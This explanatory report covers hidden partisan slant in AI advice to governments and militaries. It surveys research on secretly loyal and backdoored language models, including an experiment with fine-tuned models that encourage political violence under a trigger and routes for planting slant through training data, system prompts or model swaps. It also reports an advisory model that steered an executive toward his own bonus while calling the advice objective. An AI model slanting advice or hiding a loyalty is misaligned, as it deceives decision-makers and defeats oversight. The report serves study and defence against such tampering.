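# Covert slant toward a faction in AI advice to officials and commanders

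## What is covert slant in AI advice?

Covert slant in AI advice is a consistent, undisclosed tilt in what an AI system tells the people it advises, which makes them more likely to decide in favour of a particular actor. For example, an AI assistant might condense departmental reports into a page each morning for a head of government who has two ministers competing for the same promotion. Every sentence on the page is true, but the entry on the health minister always opens with a missed target or an overspend and mentions the new clinics further down, while the entry on the transport minister opens with the new railway line and leaves the overspend for the end. No single page would seem unfair, because any summary has to put something first. After six months, the head of government may be quite sure that one minister is competent and the other is not, without knowing where that belief came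 from.

The tilt in those pages is an *advisory slant*. The transport minister, who gains by it, is its *beneficiary*, though a beneficiary could also be a company, a party or a foreign state. The head of government is the *decision-maker*. A reader can't tell from the pages how the slant got there. It may be *ordinary bias*, which the model picked up without anyone intending it, or a *planted slant*, which someone deliberately put into the model and concealed. As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a planted slant in a government's advisory system, so concern about it is based on argument and laboratory work.

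### How a model comes to have a tilt

The assistant in the example is a language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. In pre-training, its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public internet, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until its predictions are good. In post-training, also called fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and on people's ratings of its answers, and it learns to answer questions and to decline some of them. Whoever deploys the model usually adds a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user often cannot see.

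Nobody has to write a rule about whose failures come first. The order comes from the weights and the instructions together, and a person cannot read weights the way a programmer reads code. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI models, treats this as the main difference from ordinary software. A security tool can flag an altered line of code, but a bias learned from doctored examples leaves no obvious mark on the finished system.

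Politicians can look into a human adviser's record, affiliations and ideological commitments for signs of slant. They cannot inspect a model's training data or what its developers rewarded, as *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out in a comparison of models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian bills. The same study describes a model's misalignment as a statistical residue of its training text, with no strategy behind it. That fairly describes ordinary bias, but a planted slant would have somebody's strategy behind it.

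### Secret loyalty

The idea that someone might deliberately build a hidden allegiance into an AI system goes back largely to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published that April by the research group Forethought. The report examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, and lists secret loyalties as one of three risk factors, alongside AI workforces that openly obey a single leader and exclusive access to the most capable systems. It compares a secretly loyal system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Its examples go as far as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A summary slanted by putting an overspend at the top is far less extreme, but the concept can be extended to cover it.

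Under the current definition, from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the "principal", and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that someone must have intentionally caused the model to advance the principal's interests.

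*Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model that advises a chief executive and can see a document showing that the executive's bonus depends on hitting an operating income target. Cutting discretionary investment would help hit the target but reduce the company's long-term value. The model's recommendation leaned toward securing the bonus, and the model often presented it as objective business advice. No one had told the model to favour its supervisor, and its instructions asked for objectivity. The advice was slanted toward an identifiable beneficiary, but this is not a secret loyalty, because nobody put the slant there. Intent is also in doubt in the case of xAI's Grok model, which in 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions.

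Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, prefer a wider concept. Their "hidden intentions" are covert patterns of steering in a model's output, whether an attacker introduced them or they emerged by accident from training. One of their ten categories is political manipulation through selective framing, agenda setting and the suppression of alternatives, which describes the ministers' page fairly well. They add that tendencies that look harmless individually can add up to systematic influence at scale. The wider concept may be more useful to the decision-maker, since a bad promotion does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. The narrower one matters for working out who is responsible and whether that person will try again.

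The other important condition is secrecy. If a ruling party published instructions telling its assistant to make the party's case first, readers could discount the advice as they discount a party newspaper, and opponents could complain about it. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as directives in a developer's published specification for its models. A secret loyalty is meant to escape all three. Davidson and colleagues still count AI systems that openly obey one leader as a danger in their own right.

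### Two dimensions of a loyalty

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects what the model does. At the narrow end, the model responds to a trigger the attacker fixed in advance, and at the broad end it continuously assesses the context. *Action breadth* is the range of actions the model may take when the loyalty is active, from a single action the attacker specified beforehand to whatever the model judges would serve the beneficiary.

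A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In the familiar kind, both the trigger and the behaviour are narrow. For example, an attacker might train a coding model to insert a security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, distinguishes the two threats by what the attacker has to decide. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour for a backdoor, but only the goal for a loyalty, "advance X's interests". The model must then represent who X is and what X wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery and find a suitable action.

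The particular acts that make up advisory slant depend on each morning's reports, so no one could have scripted them in advance, and no password sets them off. The model chooses whether a summary opens with the overspend, which of four options comes first, and how many words a risk gets. Each choice is small and would look defensible by itself. Kwon gives subtly biased recommendations and misleading analysis as examples of the diffuse, context-dependent things a loyal model might do.

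A broadly activated loyalty need not slant every answer. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, describes a hypothetical model loyal to Kim Jong Un that behaves normally on 99% of queries but nudges users toward Pyongyang's framings when a conversation touches on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The slant would be rare across the whole public, but a diplomat who works on sanctions would encounter it most of the day.

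Slanted advice differs even more from a single decisive act. Banerjee and Aarne describe an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target. That failure happens at a specific time and place, which gives investigators a starting point. When advice is slanted, a human makes the decision for reasons they can state, and there may never be a moment when anything visibly goes wrong.

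Experiments so far have mostly studied narrow slant. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first models with deliberately installed narrow loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour one politician. When a user voiced extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models were trained to encourage the user to act, up to and including political violence. Otherwise, they were trained to behave like normal assistants. The models encouraged the user to act in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. They did so in at most 1 in 40 conversations that didn't meet it, and at most 1 in 100 when the user's views favoured a different politician.

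This is good evidence that someone can train a model to discriminate between two similar public figures without showing favouritism elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence about advisory slant, because the behaviour Lamerton and Roger installed was so flagrant that anyone who read one of the replies would have known something was badly wrong. They place backdoors, narrow loyalties and full secret loyalties on a spectrum, ordered by how wide a range of circumstances triggers the malicious behaviour, and their own models fall in the middle.

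### Three grades of subversion

Banerjee and Aarne instead classify tampering by how sophisticated it is. They set aside sabotage, in which an attacker makes a model worse at its job, and divide the remaining category, subversion, into three grades. In subversion, the attacker gets the model to work for the attacker's ends.

Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least concerning grade. Doctored training data give the model a consistent political leaning, for instance toward the Chinese Communist Party, which they say evaluators can find simply by asking about politics repeatedly. Basic backdoors come next. They are already feasible, and they are harder to find because they can stay inactive during testing. The highest grade, which Banerjee and Aarne call the most severe long-term threat, is sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model schemes on the attacker's behalf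 across many kinds of situation without a trigger. They judged in 2026 that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this but might acquire them in the near future.

The ministers' pages share features with both the lowest grade and the top one. Banerjee and Aarne mention briefings that lean toward an adversary's interests and intelligence tools that consistently underrate an adversary's strength, but in a general list of dangers rather than under one of the grades. The pages resemble the lowest grade in having a persistent lean that requires no trigger or scheming, but they lean toward a person rather than an ideology. A model that had absorbed an ideology's positions should favor or oppose a fuel tax regardless of who proposes it. A model loyal to the transport minister would favor the tax for as long as that minister backed it, and would emphasize its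 costs once the health minister took it up. In that respect the slant belongs with the top grade, and a questionnaire about political issues might well miss it.

Slanted advice can therefore belong to the lowest grade or the highest, and the skill it takes depends on how careful it has to be. Kwon describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which other models became well disposed toward the United Kingdom after training on data from which every open reference to the country had been removed. Kwon stresses that this is far from strategic loyalty, since a model that names the UK as its favourite country is not plotting on Britain's behalf. But some slanted advice may not require strategic loyalty. A model that only has a favourable association with the transport minister would probably tend to put the railway line first. It would need to be in the top grade to hold back when an auditor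 was reading, or to save its effort for decisions so evenly balanced that a small push settles them. Banerjee and Aarne think the boundary between the grades depends more on the model's capability than on the attacker's technique, and they expect that tampering which yields a simple bias today could produce scheming in a more capable model.

### Points of entry

A slant could enter at any stage that shapes a model's behaviour. Pre-training data are the most exposed because so much of the text is public and outsiders can add to it. But outsiders have little control over the outcome. The developer's filters may discard their text, or it may not have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone could instil a sophisticated loyalty so indirectly. They recount that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got planted text into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek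 R1, but this produced a way around the model's safety rules rather than an allegiance.

Post-training data are mostly private, so tampering with them usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet these data less strictly than public text, and an insider who knows the filters is more likely to get past them.

Slant can also be introduced through an assistant's standing instructions, a route that Banerjee's earlier *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) includes. Changing these instructions requires no training. Srivastav and colleagues produced all ten of their hidden intentions in two small off-the-shelf models without changing the models themselves. Someone could also swap the model in service for another version. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that this is probably the easiest route where a company does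 not reliably prevent such swaps, because the version people use is then not the version examiners audited. The difference between what is audited and what is used matters especially for government advice, because a ministry often gets its assistant through a contractor that writes its own instructions for another developer's model. A favorable audit of that model would not cover the contractor's instructions.

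### Who might want one

Researchers disagree about who is most likely to introduce a covert slant. Davidson and colleagues rank the leaders of AI companies first, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. Executives can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Once AI systems do most of the work of building new AI systems, an executive might be able to introduce a slant without a human accomplice. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers, given their budgets and their record of operations against nuclear programmes and industrial controls, and insiders moderately likely. The main restraint on a state is the diplomatic damage it would suffer if caught. An attack could also involve both a state and insiders, since an intelligence service may recruit a company's staff.

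Some of this disagreement is about what an attacker stands to gain. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with the seizure of a country. In a 2026 essay, Banerjee worries about both company leaders and states, and expects an attacker to wait until AI can automate AI research and so pass the loyalty on to later models. A slant in briefings would benefit a faction from the first week, even with much less at stake.

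That probably lengthens the list of suspects. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority beneficiaries, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider with access to training is included. Neither count obviously includes the transport minister, or an air force competing with the navy over next year's budget. Banerjee and Aarne leave out financially motivated groups, arguing that ransomware and theft pay criminals better for less trouble. That argument is sound for criminals but less convincing for a supplier whose own assistant helps a ministry decide which contracts to renew.

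## How far do officials and commanders rely on AI advice?

By late 2026, AI models were ordinary office tools in several governments, and the US military was using AI software to help choose targets in a war. There is fairly good evidence of how many people use these systems, but very little of how much their decisions depend on them. There are three kinds of use, each closer to the decision than the last. Staff use models to draft and summarise, analysts use them to produce the assessments behind briefings, and some decision-makers put questions to a chatbot themselves.

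### Drafting and summarising

Most of the documented use is office work. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, reported that OpenAI offered the whole federal workforce a year's access for $1. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Their summary overstates this as more than 60% using it daily.

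Congressional offices largely use the same commercial AI products as the public, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Staff use them to do background research, summarize bills, and draft memos and replies to letters.

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform, in December 2025. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them almost every day. He also said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the administration took office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

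These counts are imprecise. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that figure from a top defence official, which is hard to reconcile with only 1.7 million people ever having used the platform. OpenAI's February announcement, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), gives the number of users as 3 million, but that is the number of people with access. Still, even Mazol's figure of 1.7 million is more than half the department.

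Some of this drafting goes to people with power over the drafters. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), Pentagon officials were using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress by June 2026. If a congressional aide then asks a chatbot to summarise such a report, a model will have influenced the emphasis twice before a legislator reads it.

In 2024 the European Commission introduced its own tool, GPT@EC, on an experimental basis to help staff draft and summarise documents. In Britain, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, November 2026) reported that a photographer had caught an aide to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". The government said it had not used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*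 (2026). The Scottish MP Graham Leadbitter openly writes speeches with AI, but says he chooses the subject and the evidence himself and checks that the result does what he wants.

Under Leadbitter's method, people select the evidence. A staffer who asks an AI for "the evidence on" a subject leaves that selection to the AI, and the ministers' morning page described at the start of this report would be a routine summary of this kind.

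### Analysis that feeds a briefing

The best-documented analytical system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of roughly one every four minutes.

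Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI-enabled systems combined hundreds of intelligence sources and recommended targets. Maven, the central system, identified and prioritised targets, and Anthropic's Claude added a "reasoning layer" inside it. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time intelligence took to reach aircraft cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which presumably leaves nobody time to review a warning before the crew sees it. Israel has used comparable systems, Gospel and Lavender, for years to combine intelligence and recommend targets.

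Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven is now also used well away from the battlefield, for logistics, readiness and budgeting. An air force and a navy competing for money have more to gain from a slant in budget analysis than from one in a target list. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps widened its Maven licences from 1 October. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the department's AI chief, quoted by Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. That may well be more efficient, but it leaves officers with fewer separate systems whose answers they can compare.

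Intelligence agencies do most of this work in secret. Mazol said the department would extend the most capable commercial models to its secret network, the top-secret network JWICS and special access programmes, its most tightly restricted projects. A small sign of the demand came in October 2025, when Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters he was most excited about AI that could write weekly intelligence reports and help predict events. He was already using AI to forecast supply and maintenance needs, according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*.

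Fast analysis leaves people less time to check it. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a strike. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, so it is unsettled how far AI was to blame. Nobody has suggested that the error was meant to benefit anyone. But if those reports are right, a serious mistake in the inputs got past everyone who could have stopped it, and a slight slant toward a faction would be much harder to notice.

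### Leaders who consult chatbots themselves

Several leaders have talked openly about using AI. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a "second opinion". His questions included what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. US Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare, according to *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026).

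Leaders' staff often play down such remarks afterwards. Kristersson's press secretary called the chatbots a sounding board and said no sensitive information went into them. When President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Gemini in a political dispute, his office said he used it to check legal facts and not to make government decisions.

The Army went further with General Taylor, who had told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately" and that he was asking how he makes decisions affecting his organisation and its readiness. According to Blaze Media's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, a spokesman said that Taylor used no AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions and had meant use "in a learning and exploratory capacity". Neither version is ideal evidence, because a leader may exaggerate to sound modern and a press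 office has good reason to minimise.

In the most consequential reported case, President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes *Time* magazine's account of the meeting. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

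The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. US forces were already striking Venezuelan boats, and many human analysts might have given the same answer. But the president was asking about the consequences of using force, and he got the answer from a private company's model at a meeting with that company's owner. The answer's apparent success raised his opinion of the model. Two senior Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House in October to preserve its exchanges with chatbots. They warned that the answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). Trump has said he uses AI but has declined to say how.

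Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, worries that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis, a more ordinary problem than a planted slant. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the opposite is a sensible precaution against this. It would help less against a planted slant, because the same model would also supply the opposing case.

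### One briefing, from raw reports to the desk

The documented uses of AI can be combined into a plausible account of a single briefing, though no public account follows one through every stage. Suppose a US defence secretary must decide whether to move air-defence batteries from one ally to another.

Satellites, intercepted messages and embassies produce far more reports about missile units than any staff could read. Software like Maven merges them and so determines which reports are grouped together and which are left out. It also ranks the rest, and an analyst with only an hour will start at the top. If the analyst asks a language model to explain the situation, the model selects the evidence for its answer. A staff officer then writes the assessment with help from a model, which suggests how to order the options and how much space to give each risk. An aide may use a model again to cut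 the memo to a page. The secretary reads that page and may ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and no staff member filters the answer.

A model could therefore affect which information is passed on at six points: merging, ranking, explaining, drafting, condensing and answering the secretary. The evidence is strongest for merging and ranking, which Maven already does in targeting. It is weaker for the classified memo, because at the end of August 2026 the models on GenAI.mil were cleared only for sensitive unclassified material, and Mazol described their move to secret networks as a plan.

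People can intervene at every stage, as when the analyst ignores the ranking or the officer rewrites the draft. But each mostly works with what the previous stage delivered. An officer who notices that a paragraph is one-sided can fix it in a minute, but recovering a report that the software dropped at the start requires knowing, or at least suspecting, that it existed.

### A handful of suppliers

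If several companies supplied the models along that route, one company's slant might show up as a disagreement with another company's model. But there are few companies to choose from. GenAI.mil offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The federal purchasing agreements of August 2025 covered products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies that year. Kristersson, Lee, Kyle and Burnham's aide all used Google's or OpenAI's products, though Kristersson also used a French one.

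FAI argues that a small set of companies could multiply their power by nudging outputs slightly across thousands of offices at once. The piece is advocacy, written to persuade Congress to set up an independent evaluator. Its point about scale is sound, although a careful official can put the same question to all three suppliers when one portal offers them. Officials who only ever use one supplier don't get that protection, and adoption figures don't distinguish them from those who compare answers.

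Anthropic is absent from the portal because of a dispute over what a supplier may control. The Pentagon had planned to include Claude. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district judge called the designation and the actions against the company "illegal and baseless".

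The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and in September a federal appeals court accepted that argument in a parallel case.

Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, so the case was not about secret loyalty, and being able to influence a model is not evidence of having slanted its advice. But the argument also applies to Google, OpenAI and xAI, which train and update the models they supply and could influence them too. Removing Anthropic also left the Pentagon more dependent on the other companies, although an official told Vincent that the department was building its systems to avoid being locked in to any one vendor.

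### How often does the advice change a decision?

Nobody outside these institutions knows how far officials and commanders rely on AI advice, and quite possibly nobody inside them does either. Mazol's 1.7 million includes anyone who has used GenAI.mil, whether to fill in a travel form or to compare war plans. The Ernst & Young survey measured how often employees use AI, not how often they follow it. Stanley's 13,000 is a count of targets struck. To tell how much judgement officers exercised, we would also need to know how many recommendations they rejected and why. Experiments on automation bias can measure deference under controlled conditions, but they can't show how many recommendations these officers rejected.

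Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Without such checks, he said, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. Checking for influence would be harder than checking for accuracy, because it would require a record of what the official intended before reading the advice, and few officials have reason to write that down. The chatbot exchanges that Raskin and Garcia want preserved would help only in part, because a president who had already decided on an operation could leave the same transcript as one whom the answer persuaded.

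## How can advice favour a faction without a false statement?

An adviser who never says anything false still has to choose which facts to include, what to put first and which options to offer. Psychologists and political scientists described most of the ways to slant those choices long before there were language models, and officials have used several of them on presidents.

Language models also favour one side through order and wording when their instructions give them a reason to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 imaginary decisions, each with three facts in favour and three against. The models were asked for short summaries to help someone decide. One set of instructions was neutral, while the other mentioned that an institution wanted a particular outcome, such as higher enrolment, but didn't tell the model how to bring it about. The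 models hardly ever dropped a fact because of the goal. They tended to put the favourable facts earlier, and they changed the wording even more: the net share of statements phrased in the goal's favour rose by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the instructions stated the goal openly, this is only indirect evidence about models with a concealed goal.

### Selecting and omitting facts

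The simplest method is to leave out facts that count against the favoured faction. If the advice looks complete, the reader has no reason to ask for more. FAI imagines an extreme case in which a secretly loyal model is "blind" to intelligence that incriminates the actor it favours.

A subtler method is to keep a fact and drop whatever qualifies it. The models in *JANUS* had room for all six facts, but a real briefing may have to reduce hundreds of pages to one. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models shortened sections of company filings to about 4% of their length. Other models then judged from either the full text or the summary whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad. Summaries by GPT-5.4 mini changed the verdict for 31.5% of filings, while rereading the full text changed it for 7%. The summaries kept most headline results, but caveats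 and comparisons fell from 25% of the facts in the filings to 9% in the summaries. Restoring the missing context brought back the original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16–19% when the same number of random or boilerplate facts were added instead.

The readers here were models, and human analysts might react differently. But nobody had asked the summarising models to favour anyone, and some of their summaries still leaned toward optimism and others toward pessimism. A planted slant could go unnoticed among differences like these. A reviewer can find an omission only by checking the source material, and even then lack of space could explain it.

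### Order and length

The ministers' page described earlier relied on the order of its points. Busy readers may stop after a few lines, and those who continue read the rest in light of the beginning. Length has a similar effect, because a risk that gets four sentences seems to matter more than one that gets a clause.

Headlines are the extreme case of slanting advice without a false statement. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), from the US presidential inquiry into the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that the headlines in the president's daily brief left no room for doubt or nuance, and that some were more alarmist than the text beneath them. The commission also thought that the 90-page length of the main intelligence estimate suggested plentiful evidence and encouraged people to read only the less cautious summary at the front.

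It is hard to tell from a page what order its information should have been in. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) slanted 60 news articles without altering their facts, using loaded words, grammar that made an actor more or less prominent, and the placement of information. Three models then tried to identify the slant and rewrite the articles neutrally. They undid only 1–4% of the changes to placement, the lowest rate for any of the three kinds of slant. Even when a model correctly named the kind of slant and its direction, about 93% of the edits remained. The models never saw the original articles, so a rewrite could have been fairly balanced without restoring the original order. Still, an official who suspects that a briefing is slanted shouldn't assume that a second model can correct it.

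### Gains, losses and loaded words

An adviser can describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In a classic experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. Only 22% chose it when the outcomes were described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under that programme.

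Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory. A person judges an option by adding up π(p) × v(x) over its possible outcomes, where x is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, v(x) is how good or bad it feels, and π(p) is the weight the person gives to a probability p. The feeling grows more slowly than the gain or loss itself. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which makes the certain rescue attractive. But when the question is about deaths, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which makes the gamble attractive.

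These were classroom questionnaires, and a minister usually has other advisers who can supply the opposite wording. Maoz (1990), in *Framing the National Interest*, nevertheless suspected that framing might work even better in foreign policy, because the students had complete and accurate information, which a cabinet never has.

A single word can also slant advice. Giannouris and colleagues give the example of calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Slanted wording is probably the easiest of these methods to catch, because it is visible on the page and a reader can convert lives saved into deaths by subtraction.

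### Probability and confidence

People give extra weight to certainty, and an adviser can create an impression of certainty by describing only part of a risk. Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told it worked in half of cases than when told it worked fully against one of two equally common strains. The benefit was identical, but the second description gave an impression of complete protection.

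A reader can check numbers, but words such as "likely" and "may" give an adviser more freedom, because one reader will take "may" as a warning and another as a formality. Srivastav and colleagues list strategic vagueness among the hidden intentions they describe, because it lets a model steer a reader's interpretation without making any claim that could turn out false. The way a briefing cites its sources can also create confidence. The WMD Commission found that items in the president's daily brief credited several sources without making clear that the information rested very heavily on one of them.

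### A stricter standard of proof for one side

An adviser may accept weak evidence for claims that help the faction it favours but insist on proof for claims that hurt it. This is persuasive because each demand for proof sounds rigorous.

The WMD Commission described how analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have banned weapons. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes of exactly the same size and material as those in rockets it had already declared to inspectors. Most agencies still concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, partly because they could be used that way, and treated Iraq's explanation as a cover story. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. Their suspicion had been reasonable at first but had hardened into a presumption. A double standard can therefore develop without anyone intending it, so finding one is poor evidence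 of a plot. It is also hard to see in any single document, because a reader would have to notice that an adviser treated two equally well-supported claims differently, perhaps in papers written months apart.

### The set of options

Decision-makers mostly compare the options on a list with one another, so an adviser can make a favourite look moderate by placing it between two extremes. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) quotes Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts on the Vietnam War, when policy papers offered humiliating defeat, total war and a middle option. The middle option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment, and each increase seemed reasonable by itself. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal's request for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan was the middle option between about 10,000 and 85,000.

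Experienced leaders know this trick. When Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, presented an earlier Afghanistan review in the same form, officials in the room recognised it as a stunt, according to Bob Woodward's account. The trick can also backfire. In January 2020 Firstpost carried a report that Pentagon officials had often offered presidents improbable options to make others more palatable, and were stunned when Donald Trump chose one, the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. MSNBC gave a conflicting account, in which the defence secretary, Mark Esper, set out the pros and cons and made clear that he favoured the strike.

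A middle option may also come from honest committee work. In Time's *The Rules of the Game*, Gelb said that under President Johnson, those who wanted negotiations got a bombing pause and those who wanted more bombing got more bombing, because giving everyone a share preserved the consensus.

The order in which a group takes decisions matters too. Maoz argues that an adviser can change a group's choice without changing anyone's preferences, and draws on the political scientist William Riker's work on manipulating agendas. Suppose three ministers rank plans A, B and C differently, so that one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. An adviser who wants C only has to arrange a vote between A and B first. A wins that vote, then loses to C. With a different order, the same ministers would have chosen another plan.

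Splitting one decision into several can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices between gambles on the same page, and 73% picked a pair of gambles that was plainly worse than another available pair. When they offered each pair as a single package, nobody picked the worse one. Maoz gives Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon as a political example. The cabinet had flatly rejected the full plan the previous December. Once the war began, Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, ordered advances that ministers had not approved, which forced them to accept further measures against their better judgement. Sharon did much more than advise, but an adviser could also present a large commitment as a series of small ones.

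An option paper usually stays in the files, so investigators can see which options it listed. They will find the options it left out only if somebody once proposed them in writing.

### The default

A briefing may also set the default, which is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. Keeping the default takes no effort, and people usually measure gains and losses from it. Since people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, whichever option an adviser treats as normal gets an advantage. If a budget paper uses last year's air force spending plus 5% as its baseline, holding spending level counts as a cut, and a minister who proposes it has to defend taking something away. The baseline will be written down, usually in a note or a column heading, but it is often harder to find out who chose it and why.

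### Urgency and silence

Whoever marks items as urgent influences how a leader spends the day. An issue can also seem more important because more is written about it. The WMD Commission observed that when one senior reader of the daily brief asked follow-up questions, the answers went out as further briefings, and their volume could distort other readers' sense of how much the topic mattered. A model that answers a minister's questions and also writes the next morning's summary could exaggerate a topic's importance in the same way.

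Some matters never reach the leader. *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (Gelb and Halperin, 1972) describes how the CIA's leaders won President Kennedy's approval for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. By stressing its secrecy, they persuaded Kennedy to exclude most of the experts, and they took their papers away after each meeting so that nobody could analyse them. They also falsely assured him that the invasion force could escape to the mountains if it failed, so they did more than slant true facts.

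An adviser who leaves out an option doesn't always have a sinister motive. Former White House officials said that James Mattis, Esper's predecessor, probably wouldn't have presented Trump with the option of killing Soleimani at all, according to The Week's *Trump's previous national security team reportedly talked him out of killing Soleimani*. Many people would call that prudence, but it would still have meant that an adviser had ruled out a course of action before the president could consider it. A subject that nobody raises also normally leaves no record, unlike one that is flagged as urgent.

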